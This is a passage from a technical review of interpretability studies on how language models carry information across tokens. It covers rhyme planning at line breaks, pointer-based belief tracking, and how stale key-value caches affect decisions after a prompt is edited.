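Chauhan and colleagues also set states to zero, with results that are harder to interpret. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the model did well when only the question mark kept its state, but badly when only the periods were zeroed, even though the question mark was still intact. They suspect that the many other tokens dilute the question mark's contribution. Either way, a drop in accuracy after zeroing a token doesn't establish that the token held something the model needed. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens from prompts lowers benchmark scores. This result calls for similar caution, because the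 deletions make the text ungrammatical as well as removing possible carriers.

The best test in large models uses rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and let them write the second. The line break is a natural place to store the rhyme. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break, and in the largest models they predicted it clearly better from there than from the first word of the new line.

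Ma and Rui then replaced the states at one position in all layers with those from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". The table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the new word.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B takes the rhyme from the line break. The others take it from the rhyming word itself, even where a probe can read the rhyme at the line break. The two columns can add up to more than 100 because replacing the last word also changes what the model computes at the line break. The sample is small, with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions for each, but the gap between 67 percent and 1 or 2 percent is too large for that to matter much.

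Size alone doesn't account for the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) examined the same question by adding the average difference between two rhymes to the hidden state. This worked at the last word in all models, and at the line break in Claude Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma models' design or training may encourage this use of the line break, but neither paper identifies what is responsible.

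Models can also use hidden copies at tokens that mark no boundary. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave models problems followed by a row of meaningless dots, then replaced the cached states at the dots with those from a run that had a different intermediate value. In one test with 50 dots, the other run's answer rose from 88th to 18th in the model's ranking. Replacing the states at only the 12 positions where the intermediate value was easiest to decode produced 93 percent of the shift. When a replacement changed the model's answer, the new answer usually wasn't the other run's, so the dots evidently weren't the only source the model used.

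Transformers therefore commonly collect information at punctuation, but a given model may not depend on this for a given task. Li found stored conclusions at delimiters, whereas Mao and colleagues found that delimiters were a poor guide to which states need repair after an edit.

### How deep the source matters

In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of changing the last word's state drops sharply at around layer 30 of 62, just as the effect of changing the line break's state rises. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57 percent of completions took the new rhyme, compared with 63 percent when they replaced the line break's whole state at the best single layer. In later layers, changing the last word's state has little effect because the model has already read it.

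Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, had looked for such a depth more generally. They asked three 32-layer models with 6 to 7 billion parameters for the capitals of countries, and altered the hidden states of earlier tokens at a chosen layer $k$. Three of their alterations gave results that look similar but mean different things.

| Alteration at layer $k$ | Result | What it implies |
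|---|---|---|
| Swap the state at "Italy" for the state at "France" | In the top third of layers, the answer stays "Rome"; lower down it becomes "Paris" | The model has finished reading the country's name |
| Replace all earlier states with random vectors | Little or no loss in roughly the top 30% | The position giving the answer already holds what it needs |
| Freeze all earlier states, so that higher layers reuse those from layer $k$ | Little or no loss in roughly the top half | Earlier positions need no further processing |

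The swap alone doesn't show where the country's identity has gone. It could be at the question mark or at another token in between. Random vectors destroy those copies too, so if the model still answers correctly, the information must be at the current position. Freezing is probably harmless so much earlier because it destroys nothing and the model can keep reading the source.

The same pattern appears in a newer, larger model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) had OLMo-2-13B read that a linguist will see a student, then complete a sentence saying who the student will be seen by. Transplanting the state at "linguist" changed the answer in the early layers, but in the late layers only transplanting the final token's state did.

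The depth at which a model stops reading the source depends heavily on the task and the model. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used questions about a paragraph of text, Llama2-7B tolerated random vectors after 25 to 27 layers, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully recovered. A math model adding and subtracting single digits tolerated them only in the top tenth of its layers. In the rhyming task, Ma and Rui describe the last word as highly effective across every layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so there is no clear point at which those models stop reading it.

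Some of these failures may have little to do with missing information. In the arithmetic task, accuracy fell to chance when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention altogether, even if only in the highest layers. But the same model could still do the task when they replaced the earlier tokens' content with random vectors in the top tenth of its layers. This suggests that the upper layers need attention to add something of a familiar kind, whatever its content, which seems more likely than their explanation that arithmetic needs every token all the way through.

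### Neutral filler and zeros

In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of missing content and unfamiliar input. They let a model process a prompt normally, then overwrote the prompt's cached keys and values in a chosen layer and every layer above it. They replaced them either with zeros or with the keys and values from a neutral prompt, which had the usual chat markers around the letter "a" repeated to the same length.

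Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, normally solved 90 percent of a sample of GSM8K word problems. With filler states in the top six layers, it solved 88 percent. With zeros in those layers, it solved 48 percent, and with zeros in the top nine, it solved 1 percent. Filler also did better than zeros in two 8-billion-parameter models and in Gemma-3-4B, and on programming problems as well as arithmetic.

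The filler result is good evidence that the problem's content has moved beyond the prompt by the upper layers. The filler replaces the entire prompt in those layers, which removes the source and any hidden copies at punctuation or elsewhere in the prompt. A model that still solves the problem must have carried what it needs to the position where it is writing through the lower 30 layers. But those layers keep their real states, and the model reads the problem from them again for every new token, so the result shows only that the model can do without the prompt's content in its top six layers.

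Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form, not its content. This explains why zeros do so much damage. A key of all zeros gets a score of exactly 0 with every query, so it still takes a share of the attention weight, while its zero value contributes nothing. Attention also tends to concentrate on the first few tokens of a text, and zeroing removes this familiar target. With zeros in the top nine layers, the model's answer to a problem about dog grooming degenerated into repetitions of the word "dog". Because the model had stopped functioning, its failure can't show that it needed the content of the lost states. The experiment does not show which aspect of the form matters, since the filler preserved the chat markers, length and positions together.

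The need for a familiar format and the movement of information are compatible explanations, and the example outputs suggest that both apply. With filler in the top nine layers, the model wrote fluent arithmetic about the same dog grooming problem, but took 10 percent off the $100 price instead of 30. In another problem, it changed the people's names. So at that depth, some details of the prompt still had to come from the upper layers.

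The damage also shrinks if the model writes part of its answer before the replacement. With filler in the top nine layers, a head start of 25 tokens brought accuracy to 87 percent. By then the model has often restated some of the problem's numbers, and its own words keep their real states. With zeros, it needed about 170 tokens. That is barely a recovery, because the median solution is only 147 tokens long and most answers were complete before the zeros arrived.

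The model still depends on the source when the replacement starts at a lower layer. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to sort points by their distance from the origin using merge sort. After it had written 15 tokens, they replaced the prompt's states from layer 12 upward with those of a request to sort email addresses using bubble sort. The model went on to write a bubble sort that compared email domains, but inside a function called "sort_points_by_distance", a name it had presumably finished writing before the replacement.

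## Story characters' beliefs: carrying a pointer instead of the value

A model can answer a question about an earlier value without having copied that value forward. A later state may hold only an address, such as "the second drink in the story", and attention can use that address to fetch the drink from its source when needed. If the source is edited, a copied value is out of date, but an address leads to whatever the source now holds.

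The most detailed account of such addresses is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models track what the characters in a story believe.

### Two characters and two drinks

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what one of them believes one of the containers holds. Under its instructions, characters know only what they did or saw themselves, so the right answers for Bob are "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

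The main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered 95 percent of such questions correctly. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct also did well, and experiments on them suggested the same mechanism. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly. Several smaller models got most of the questions wrong, and the results don't explain what happens inside those models.

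According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind to appear. They call these labels ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. A small part of the hidden state holds the label, separately from the word itself.

The state at "Bob" can't contain "beer", because that word comes later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the state can still contain a label that a later state associates with the value. In these stories the drink comes last, so its state can also contain the labels of the character and the container before it. The state at "coffee" contains the word itself, its label as the second drink, and the labels of the second character and the second container.

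Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model copies the labels of Carla and the cup into the question, and from there to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". It then retrieves the answer in two steps:

1. The labels "second character" and "second container" match the ones stored at "coffee". Attention brings back the label "second drink", but not yet the word.
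2. The label "second drink" matches the coffee's own label, and attention brings back "coffee".

Each step is a lookback. The label at the later token is the pointer, the matching label at the earlier token is the address, and whatever attention brings back is the payload. In the attention formula, the pointer shapes the query $q$, the address shapes the key $k_j$, and the payload travels in the value vector $v_j$. If matching labels score 4 and other labels score 0, the coffee's weight is

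$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.98$$

and the beer's is 0.02. These weights depend only on the labels, so they would be the same for any two drinks.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model uses this roundabout method because it has no information, while reading the story, about which question will follow. Storing labels next to each drink makes the drink easy to find later, without working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

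### Transplanting the pointer and transplanting the content

Just before the answer, the state at the colon could hold "second drink" or "coffee", and the model would answer correctly either way. To find out which it holds, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the original story and replaced the state at the colon, one layer at a time, with the state from another story. The other story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks.

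| | First sentence | Second sentence | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | Carla, cup | coffee |
| Other story | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, another new drink | Carla, cup | tea |

In the other story, the right answer is the first drink, which is tea. If the transplanted state holds a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. If the state holds the content, the model should answer "tea", although nobody in the original story has tea. If it holds neither, the answer should stay "coffee".

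Transplants at any layer from 34 to 52 of the model's 80 layers consistently made it answer "beer". Transplants after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The model apparently retrieves the word between layers 52 and 56, and holds only a pointer to it before then.

The answer "beer" is strong evidence because it is wrong for both prompts. Copying the other story's answer could only produce "tea".

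Prakash and colleagues tested the addresses using a copy of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the state at "beer" with the state at "beer" from the reversed story, where beer is the second drink, and did the same for "coffee". This changed only the words' labels. In layers 33 to 38, it made the model give the other drink.

In layers 20 to 34, changing the labels at the characters and containers also changed the answer, but only when the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the new labels reached both the addresses and the pointers, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same.

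Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which gives Bob a belief about the cup. Transplanting this sentence's states from another story worked in layers 10 to 23, and transplanting those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither transplant worked alone but the two together did, as one would expect if each replaces only half of a matching pair.

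The evidence from more natural text is more limited. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, transplants moved a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the content after layer 59, much as in the restaurant stories. But the labels occupied different parts of the hidden state, and Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all of their experiments on it.

### Binding identifiers and order of mention

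The idea of a shared label goes back to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, a binding ID. The state at entity $E_k$ encodes the entity and $k$, and the state at attribute $A_k$ encodes the attribute and $k$. To answer a question about $E_k$, the model looks for the attribute with the same $k$. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the stored states of two attributes, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so the label must have moved with the state.

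Later work showed that such labels can be moved between unrelated texts. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models a list of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and replaced the state at the last token with the state from a second prompt, whose list had different names and foods. If the second prompt asked about its third fact, a transplanted pointer should make the model answer with the third fact of the first list. Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted answer in 80.9 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.3 percent. The models rarely gave the answer from the second list.

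These labels are based on the order of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, when the question was about someone in Carol's position, the state was closer to the typical state for a second fact at least 96 percent of the time.

### Pointing by position, by name or directly

Order works less well as a pointer in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine it with two other kinds of pointer. They designed transplants in which each kind would lead to a different answer.

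Their original prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers moved the state at the last token from the second prompt into the original.

| What the transplanted state points to | Answer in the original prompt |
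|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

In longer lists of 20 groups of three linked words, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, where names and direct pointers mattered more, position accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many of the rest were the right kind of word from a nearby group. A formula combining position, names and direct pointers reproduced Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

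A direct pointer to "pie" is easy to confuse with a copy of the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the original prompt. A transplant at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but a transplant one layer later did. The earlier state seems to have contained enough information to find the word in the text, but not to produce it without the text.

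Models need something like this to answer questions such as "Who loves pie?", because the answer, "Ann", comes before "pie" in the sentence. The state at "Ann" therefore can't include "pie" as an address, so the model first has to get a pointer to "Ann" from somewhere else.

### Values that change partway through

The characters' beliefs about beer stay the same throughout the restaurant stories. When a text changes a value, a model could compute and store the new value as it reads the change, or wait until a question requires it. Most of the direct evidence suggests that models wait.

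*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe seven boxes, give instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and then ask about one box. Linear probes on the last token of CodeLlama-13B detected whether an object was in that box with almost 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Probes for the location of objects in all boxes stayed below 30 percent, compared with 12 percent by chance. The updated contents also could not be decoded from the instructions that changed them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question.

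The models handle "remove the jar from Box 2" by suppressing "jar" as an answer everywhere, not just for Box 2. This shortcut should cause certain errors, which Tang and colleagues then found.

Failed probes are weak evidence that information is missing, but interventions support a similar conclusion. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. When asked about Box R, the model took "sock" directly from its original mention. The swap changed which box's label the model used to look up the object.

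They found a group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that appears to make this choice. When they transplanted the heads' attention patterns from a prompt that required the other position, the score (logit) of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control where the other prompt had different objects but the same position, the score of the new object rose by only 0.26. The control is of limited use because attention weights determine where a head reads and can't by themselves bring in a word from another prompt. The large rise for "rabbit" is better evidence that these heads select the source.

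The most direct comparison of pointer and value comes from short programs. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B assignments such as a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, followed by a = b + 1, which changes a to 19. They replaced the cached states of the last line with states from a program that had the same values but ended in a = c + 1.

With the transplant, the model answered 21 in 64 percent of cases, up from 1 percent without it. The answer could have come from the line c = 20 or from a result already stored in the transplanted line. When the researchers masked the line c = 20, the model never answered 21, so it had been using the transplanted states to decide where to read.

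The transplanted line did hold usable information about values, though. Wu and Shomali trained a small adapter that changed only how the model reads the cache when it processes the question and answer. In a version of the task with boxes, they masked all descriptions of the contents and left only an instruction to swap two boxes visible. The original models named the right object in at most 6 percent of cases, while the trained versions did so in 75 to 100 percent. The adapter may have learned to compute the answer from the cached states instead of reading it off, but either way the unmodified models made little use of the information in those states.

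Models can also learn other ways to work through changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to follow a series of rearrangements, and these models learned to combine the rearrangements with one another to work out the final positions. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models have less need to combine changes this way because the text names every object and box. Cai and Cai found that models could infer an earlier state from a later event under some phrasings but not others, even when they understood both phrasings equally well.

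If a model waits for the question before looking up a value, the old value stays in place. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 changes of mind in dialogues. After the change, the old value was still readable at its original mention with 87 to 90 percent accuracy, and the new value was readable at its own mention with 89 to 94 percent accuracy. A model that uses pointers therefore has to find the latest mention.

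This step often fails when there are many updates. In *When Context Changes* (2026), prompts repeatedly assigned new values to the same variable. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. In the matched test, 320-line prompts without reassignments caused no errors, so length was not the problem. The errors would make sense if the address consisted mainly of the variable's name, which matches every assignment to it equally well.

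### What a pointer predicts after an edit

Suppose an editor changes the beer to wine and replaces only the cached states at that word, leaving all later states stale. Under a pure pointer scheme, no later state contains "beer". A question about Bob and the bottle still leads to the first drink, with the same weights as before, and receives

$$o = 0.98\,v_{\text{wine}} + 0.02\,v_{\text{coffee}}$$

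The model outputs "wine", and recovery is 1. If the output came entirely from a copy made before the edit, it would be "beer", and recovery would be 0.

The prediction for the restaurant stories is an inference, because Prakash and colleagues did not test a stale cache. In their closest experiment, they replaced a drink with a random word and then restored the original hidden state at that position, which brought back the original answer. But the model then recomputed the higher layers of all later tokens, so the restored drink could affect them.

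Wu and Shomali come closer to a real test. In one experiment, the transplanted line swapped two variables, and its cached states came from a program where those variables had other values. This resembles changing a program's assignments without updating the states of its last line. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B applied the swap to the current values in 82 percent of cases and gave the old program's result in about 1 percent. We would expect this if the line's states carried a pointer instead of the values, although only one short line was stale and the question came straight after it.

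The prediction also depends on what the editor changes. A label such as "first drink" stays valid when the drink changes, but a name used as an address becomes outdated when the name changes. If an editor changes "Tim" to "Tom" in "Tim loves tea" and replaces only the states at the name, the stale state at "tea" may still have "Tim" as its address. To answer a question about Tom, the model would then have to find the tea by position. A stored direct pointer to a word that no longer appears would probably retrieve nothing, as with "cod". No experiment described here tests either case in an edited cache.

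Following a pointer can also create a hidden copy, because the state where the model follows it then holds the value itself, as the state at the colon does after layer 56. In "so the report is due on 12 March", the state at "on" could get the date this way, if the model uses a pointer to retrieve it from the first sentence while reading the prompt. The copy would then remain after an edit to that sentence. The restaurant stories avoid this because nothing between the drink and the question requires the model to retrieve the drink.

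A pure pointer scheme fits best when the answer is a word in the source and the model needs it only at the end. Li tested decisions that depend on a changed field. Replacing the field's own states had almost no effect on those decisions, except when the question was close to a verbatim lookup.

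## An order status changed inside the cache

Suppose a language model works as a shop's support agent and is allowed to cancel only pending orders. The prompt gives an order's status. When that status changes from pending to shipped, the right decision changes from cancelling to refusing. Li used this task, and others with the same structure, to find out which cached states the decision depends on.

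### Four caches for one prompt

Li compares four versions of the cache:

| Cache | States at the status | States after the status | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Pending | Computed from "pending" | 0 by definition |
| Source only | Shipped | Computed from "pending" | Near 0 |
| Everything downstream | Shipped | Recomputed from "shipped" | 1.0 |
| Fresh prefill | Shipped | Computed from "shipped" | 1 by definition |

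The 1.0 is mostly a check on the method. Nothing before the status depends on it, so recomputing everything from the status onward should produce a cache that matches a fresh one. The main finding is the near-zero result for the source-only cache. Li estimates that the status's own keys and values drive less than 1 percent of the decision. Transplanting and recomputing give the same new states here because the states before the status are correct.

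Li prints one prompt of this kind in full. It gives a customer's account role, which changes from "verified admin" to "suspended user". It also says the agent must escalate a suspended user's requests and do nothing else. Thirty irrelevant rules follow, then a list of tools, a request for a refund and an instruction to choose the next action. The prompt has about 958 tokens, and the role is two of them.

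The result doesn't depend on this template. Recovery from refreshing only the source was between −0.012 and 0.006 when the decision required a two-step lookup, and between −0.012 and 0.054 when the prompt read like an ordinary conversation.

So the old decision must come from the states after the source. They could hold a copy of the old value, such as "pending", or a conclusion drawn from it, such as "cancel the order".

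### Changing the rule instead of the status

To tell a copy from a conclusion, Li kept the account role the same and changed one word of the rule. In this version, the agent must escalate requests from the one role the rule names and carry out requests from any other role.

| Account role in the prompt | Rule names verified admins | Rule names suspended users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified admin | Escalate | Refund |
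| Suspended user | Refund | Escalate |

The two prompts in the first row differ in a single token, and Li copied states from one run into the other. Copying only the state at the changed rule word had no effect, with recoveries between −0.007 and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the states after that word changed the decision completely, with recoveries between 0.998 and 1.009. Results were nearly the same on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

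The role is identical in both prompts, so a copy of the role can't explain the change. Li takes this as evidence of a stored conclusion, but a copy of the rule word could also explain the change. A later state might hold "the rule names suspended users", which the last position might then compare with the role.

Another of Li's tests makes this unlikely. Li replaced all the downstream states with those from a different prompt that leads to the same conclusion. In the table above, such a prompt differs in both the role and the rule word. If the last position compared a copied rule word with the original role, the decision would have flipped. Instead, it moved by only 2 to 4 percent of the gap between the two answers.

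The later states could still hold copies of both words, which the model could compare. The best evidence against this comes from Li, who averaged the hidden states at one later token over prompts that call for escalation and subtracted the average over prompts that don't. Each group contains both roles and both rule words equally often, so copies of the individual words should cancel out and leave only the conclusion.

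In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the hidden state along this difference gave a recovery of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Replacing the whole state at that token had about two and a half times as much effect. The same test gave 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.07 in Mistral-7B, and close to nothing in Qwen3-8B. Li suggests that in Qwen3-8B the model's answer was too strongly fixed for a change at one position to matter. The evidence that later states drive the decision is therefore strong in all these models, but the evidence that they hold a conclusion in the strict sense is best in Llama.

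### Where the conclusion is stored

Li also copied downstream states one position at a time, ranked the positions by their effect, and then copied the top eight together. For comparison, Li copied eight random positions.

| Model | Recovery from the top eight | Recovery from eight random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
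| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In the account-role prompt, the strongest positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and some of the instruction tokens just before the answer. The punctuation works much like the commas in the sentiment stories. By the end of the rule, the model has processed both the role and what follows from it, so it can determine that a refund is forbidden before the customer asks for one. The instruction tokens come after the request, when the model can already select an action.

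Li infers from the first three models that a few specific tokens hold the conclusion. The random positions are weak support for this, because eight random picks would mostly miss even a conclusion stored at 50 of several hundred positions. The stronger evidence is that eight positions accounted for about three quarters of the effect, and 16 for 86 to 92 percent.

The conclusion is spread much more widely across positions in Gemma and Mistral, where eight random positions recovered about half of the decision. But those two models worked on the order-status task, while the other three chose between tools as in the account-role prompt, so the difference could come from the task instead of the model.

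An engineer also can't use a ranking based on transplants to decide which states to recompute. On Qwen3-4B, transplanting eight states recovered 0.74 of the decision, but restoring full accuracy required recomputing more than 64 chosen positions. On Qwen3-8B, it required recomputing about four. Li calls the method unreliable for this reason, and Mao and colleagues later found that positions ranked by transplant mostly fail when they are actually recomputed.

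Li also inserted a false conclusion into an otherwise correct cache. The field and the rule still implied the original decision, but the states after them came from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The decision followed the inserted states almost completely, with recoveries of 0.99, 0.98 and 1.02 on the three main models.

This resembles the source-only cache in reverse, since in both cases the field implies one decision and the later states imply another. It is therefore less independent as confirmation than it seems. The new finding is that replacing only the eight strongest positions changed the answer in most cases, even though every visible word of the prompt still supported the old one.

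### Writing the conclusion and reading it

If the model stores a conclusion and reads it later, the conclusion should appear at the storing token in a lower layer than at the position that gives the answer. Li used a linear probe on one of the later tokens to look for the stored conclusion, and the logit lens to look for the conclusion at the answer position. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, showing which answer would score highest if the remaining layers left that state unchanged.

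In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probe could read the conclusion 31 percent of the way through the network, at about layer 10. The answer favored at the answer position became final 73 percent of the way through, at about layer 23. The corresponding depths were 39 and 75 percent in Qwen3-8B, 26 and 48 percent in Gemma-2-9B, and 19 and 47 percent in Mistral-7B.

The sequence fits Li's account in every model. The size of the gap is less informative because the two methods measure different things. A probe can detect a conclusion as soon as it is present in any linear form, while the logit lens detects it only once the state favours a particular output word. The answer position may therefore have received the conclusion some layers before the logit lens shows it, and held it in another form.

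Li also identified the attention heads that read the conclusion. Copying these heads' outputs at the answer position from a run with the other conclusion changes the decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest head recovered 0.19 of the decision, the top five recovered 0.59 and the top 12 recovered 0.78. The top 12 heads recovered between 0.72 and 0.82 in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, while random heads recovered almost nothing. The strongest heads are in late layers and attend to the tokens that hold the conclusion.

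The heads that write the conclusion were harder to isolate. Replacing the outputs of the strongest ones at a single later token recovered only 0.08 to 0.28 of the decision, presumably because the model writes the conclusion to many tokens. Attention contributed 82 to 92 percent of the difference between the two conclusions in Gemma-2-9B and about 60 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the other two models, attention and the MLPs contributed about equally.

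Li calls this a "distributed write, concentrated read" and adds that the stored conclusion alone governs the decision. The second claim is slightly too strong. When Li replaced only the states identified as holding the conclusion, recovery was between 0.68 and 0.82. When Li replaced the other downstream states instead, recovery was still between 0.18 and 0.32. Most of the effect travels through the identified states, but about a quarter travels through other positions.

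Li also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state down into a small number of active features. Two of these features separated the two conclusions perfectly, so the conclusion was readable from them, but setting the best one to its value under the opposite conclusion barely changed the decision. Setting the top three recovered 0.30 and the top ten recovered 0.50, so the model evidently encodes the conclusion many times over, even within a single token.

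### Corrections the model acts on

A stored conclusion explains why refreshing the source fails, and it also suggests what might work. The answer has to depend on states that the model computes after the change, with the new value in view. Li compared several ways of arranging this on Qwen3-8B, using eight tasks and no written reasoning:

| Change | Correct decisions | Share of the prompt computed again |
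|---|---|---|
| None (stale cache) | 0.00 | 0% |
| Refresh the source only | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| Recompute the states whose keys and values changed most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| Append a correction | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Refresh the source and append a correction | 1.00 | 12.6% |
| Move the field to the end of the prompt | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| Fresh prefill | 1.00 | 100% |

The correction is one line saying that the account role has changed, what the new role is, and that the model should apply it. A more forceful version telling the model to ignore its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate the case worked less well. Refreshing the source in addition to adding the correction made no difference to accuracy in this comparison.

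The correction may work for two reasons. It gives the model a new source close to the answer, and because Li placed it before the final instructions, the model also had to process those instructions again. Some of the strongest carriers in the account-role prompt were instruction tokens, so the correction replaced part of the stale conclusion as well as competing with the rest. Separating the two effects would require a test that refreshes the source and recomputes the instructions without adding a correction, which Li's comparison does not include.

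Independent evidence suggests that an explicit update can override a hidden copy. In experiments by Cai and Cai, where a later passage held an old value that didn't appear in its text, an explicit later update determined the answer in all 96 cases.

Refreshing only the source always gave the right decision when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, and never did when it had to answer directly. The model writes its reasoning after the edit, so each new token can attend to the updated field. Once it writes down the new value, it also has a fresh copy close to the answer.

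In one recorded run with a fresh cache, the model escalated the refund after 249 tokens of reasoning. With the stale cache, it reasoned for 269 tokens and still treated the customer as a verified admin. With only the source refreshed, it reached the right decision after 926 tokens. Reasoning alone didn't fix the error, and refreshing only the source, which seemed to take almost no computation, shifted much of the work from reading the prompt to writing the answer. The extra length may reflect a conflict between the new role and the old conclusion still in the cache, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

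Reasoning helps in other settings too. Li had models consult a long user profile and changed one fact in it. With reasoning, refreshing only that fact gave the right decision in 92 percent of cases on Qwen3-1.7B and in 98 to 100 percent on three larger Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B, even with reasoning, appending a correction did significantly better than refreshing the fact. Li's explanation is that a chain of thought helps only if it goes back to the changed fact, which some models do more reliably than others.

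Appended corrections suit ordinary serving software because they leave the start of the prompt unchanged. In Li's test on a live server, 98.5 percent of prompt cache lookups still succeeded after a correction, compared with 1 percent when the new value replaced the old one early in the prompt. An appended correction also affects only one conversation. When Li changed the model's weights instead, the model made the new decision for the target order but also refused to cancel eight other orders that were pending.

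However, corrections accumulate in the text as written copies. Li tested their effect with a 28-turn conversation in which an access level changed every turn and the model never recomputed the older states. Its output scores stayed very close to those from a full prefill of the same text, with no sign that the gap was growing. But the full prefill also included every outdated correction, and its answers were right only 52 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model. The test therefore shows that stale hidden states add little error beyond that of a full prefill, but not that a model can keep track of a long series of corrections.

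### Where the source still matters

Li's abstract gives less than 1 percent as a general result across four model families, but the paper's results vary more than that. On the order-status task, refreshing the source alone recovered 0.5 percent of the decision in Gemma-2-9B and 13.7 percent in Mistral-7B. The Mistral figure is far from full recovery, but it is a noticeable direct effect.

Refreshing the source has a larger effect when the answer nearly repeats the source. It recovered between 0.25 and 0.63 when the model only had to report an attribute from the prompt. Li therefore limits the claim to derived conclusions. This makes sense, because the model can look up a status when asked for it, but may already have computed what the status permits while processing the rule.

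Wu and Shomali studied short programs at the other extreme. When they hid only the line containing the value that the last instruction needed, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 93 percent to zero, even though the instruction's own states contained a usable trace of that value.

The result for Llama-3.1-70B fits the general claim less well. Li edited one fact in a user profile and asked for a decision without reasoning. Refreshing the fact alone recovered 0.55 of the decision. Recomputing 16 later positions raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all of them raised it to 0.94. More than half of the decision therefore depended on the source in this model, although later states clearly contributed and Li presents the rise as a repeat of the main finding.

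The layout of the prompt may explain much of this. The profile came just before the question, and Li had computed its states in isolation before inserting them. At that point, the model had not yet read the request the facts applied to, so it had less opportunity to store a conclusion. By contrast, the cached text in the account-role prompt included the rule, the request and the final instructions.

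If so, stored conclusions should be weaker whenever the question comes after the model has cached the document. Cai and Cai cached text without the eventual question and found that models could not recover derived verdicts above chance unless the text prompted them to work out the verdict in advance. Model size could also matter, since the 70-billion-parameter model is much larger than those in Li's main tests, and the profile test doesn't separate the effects of size and layout.

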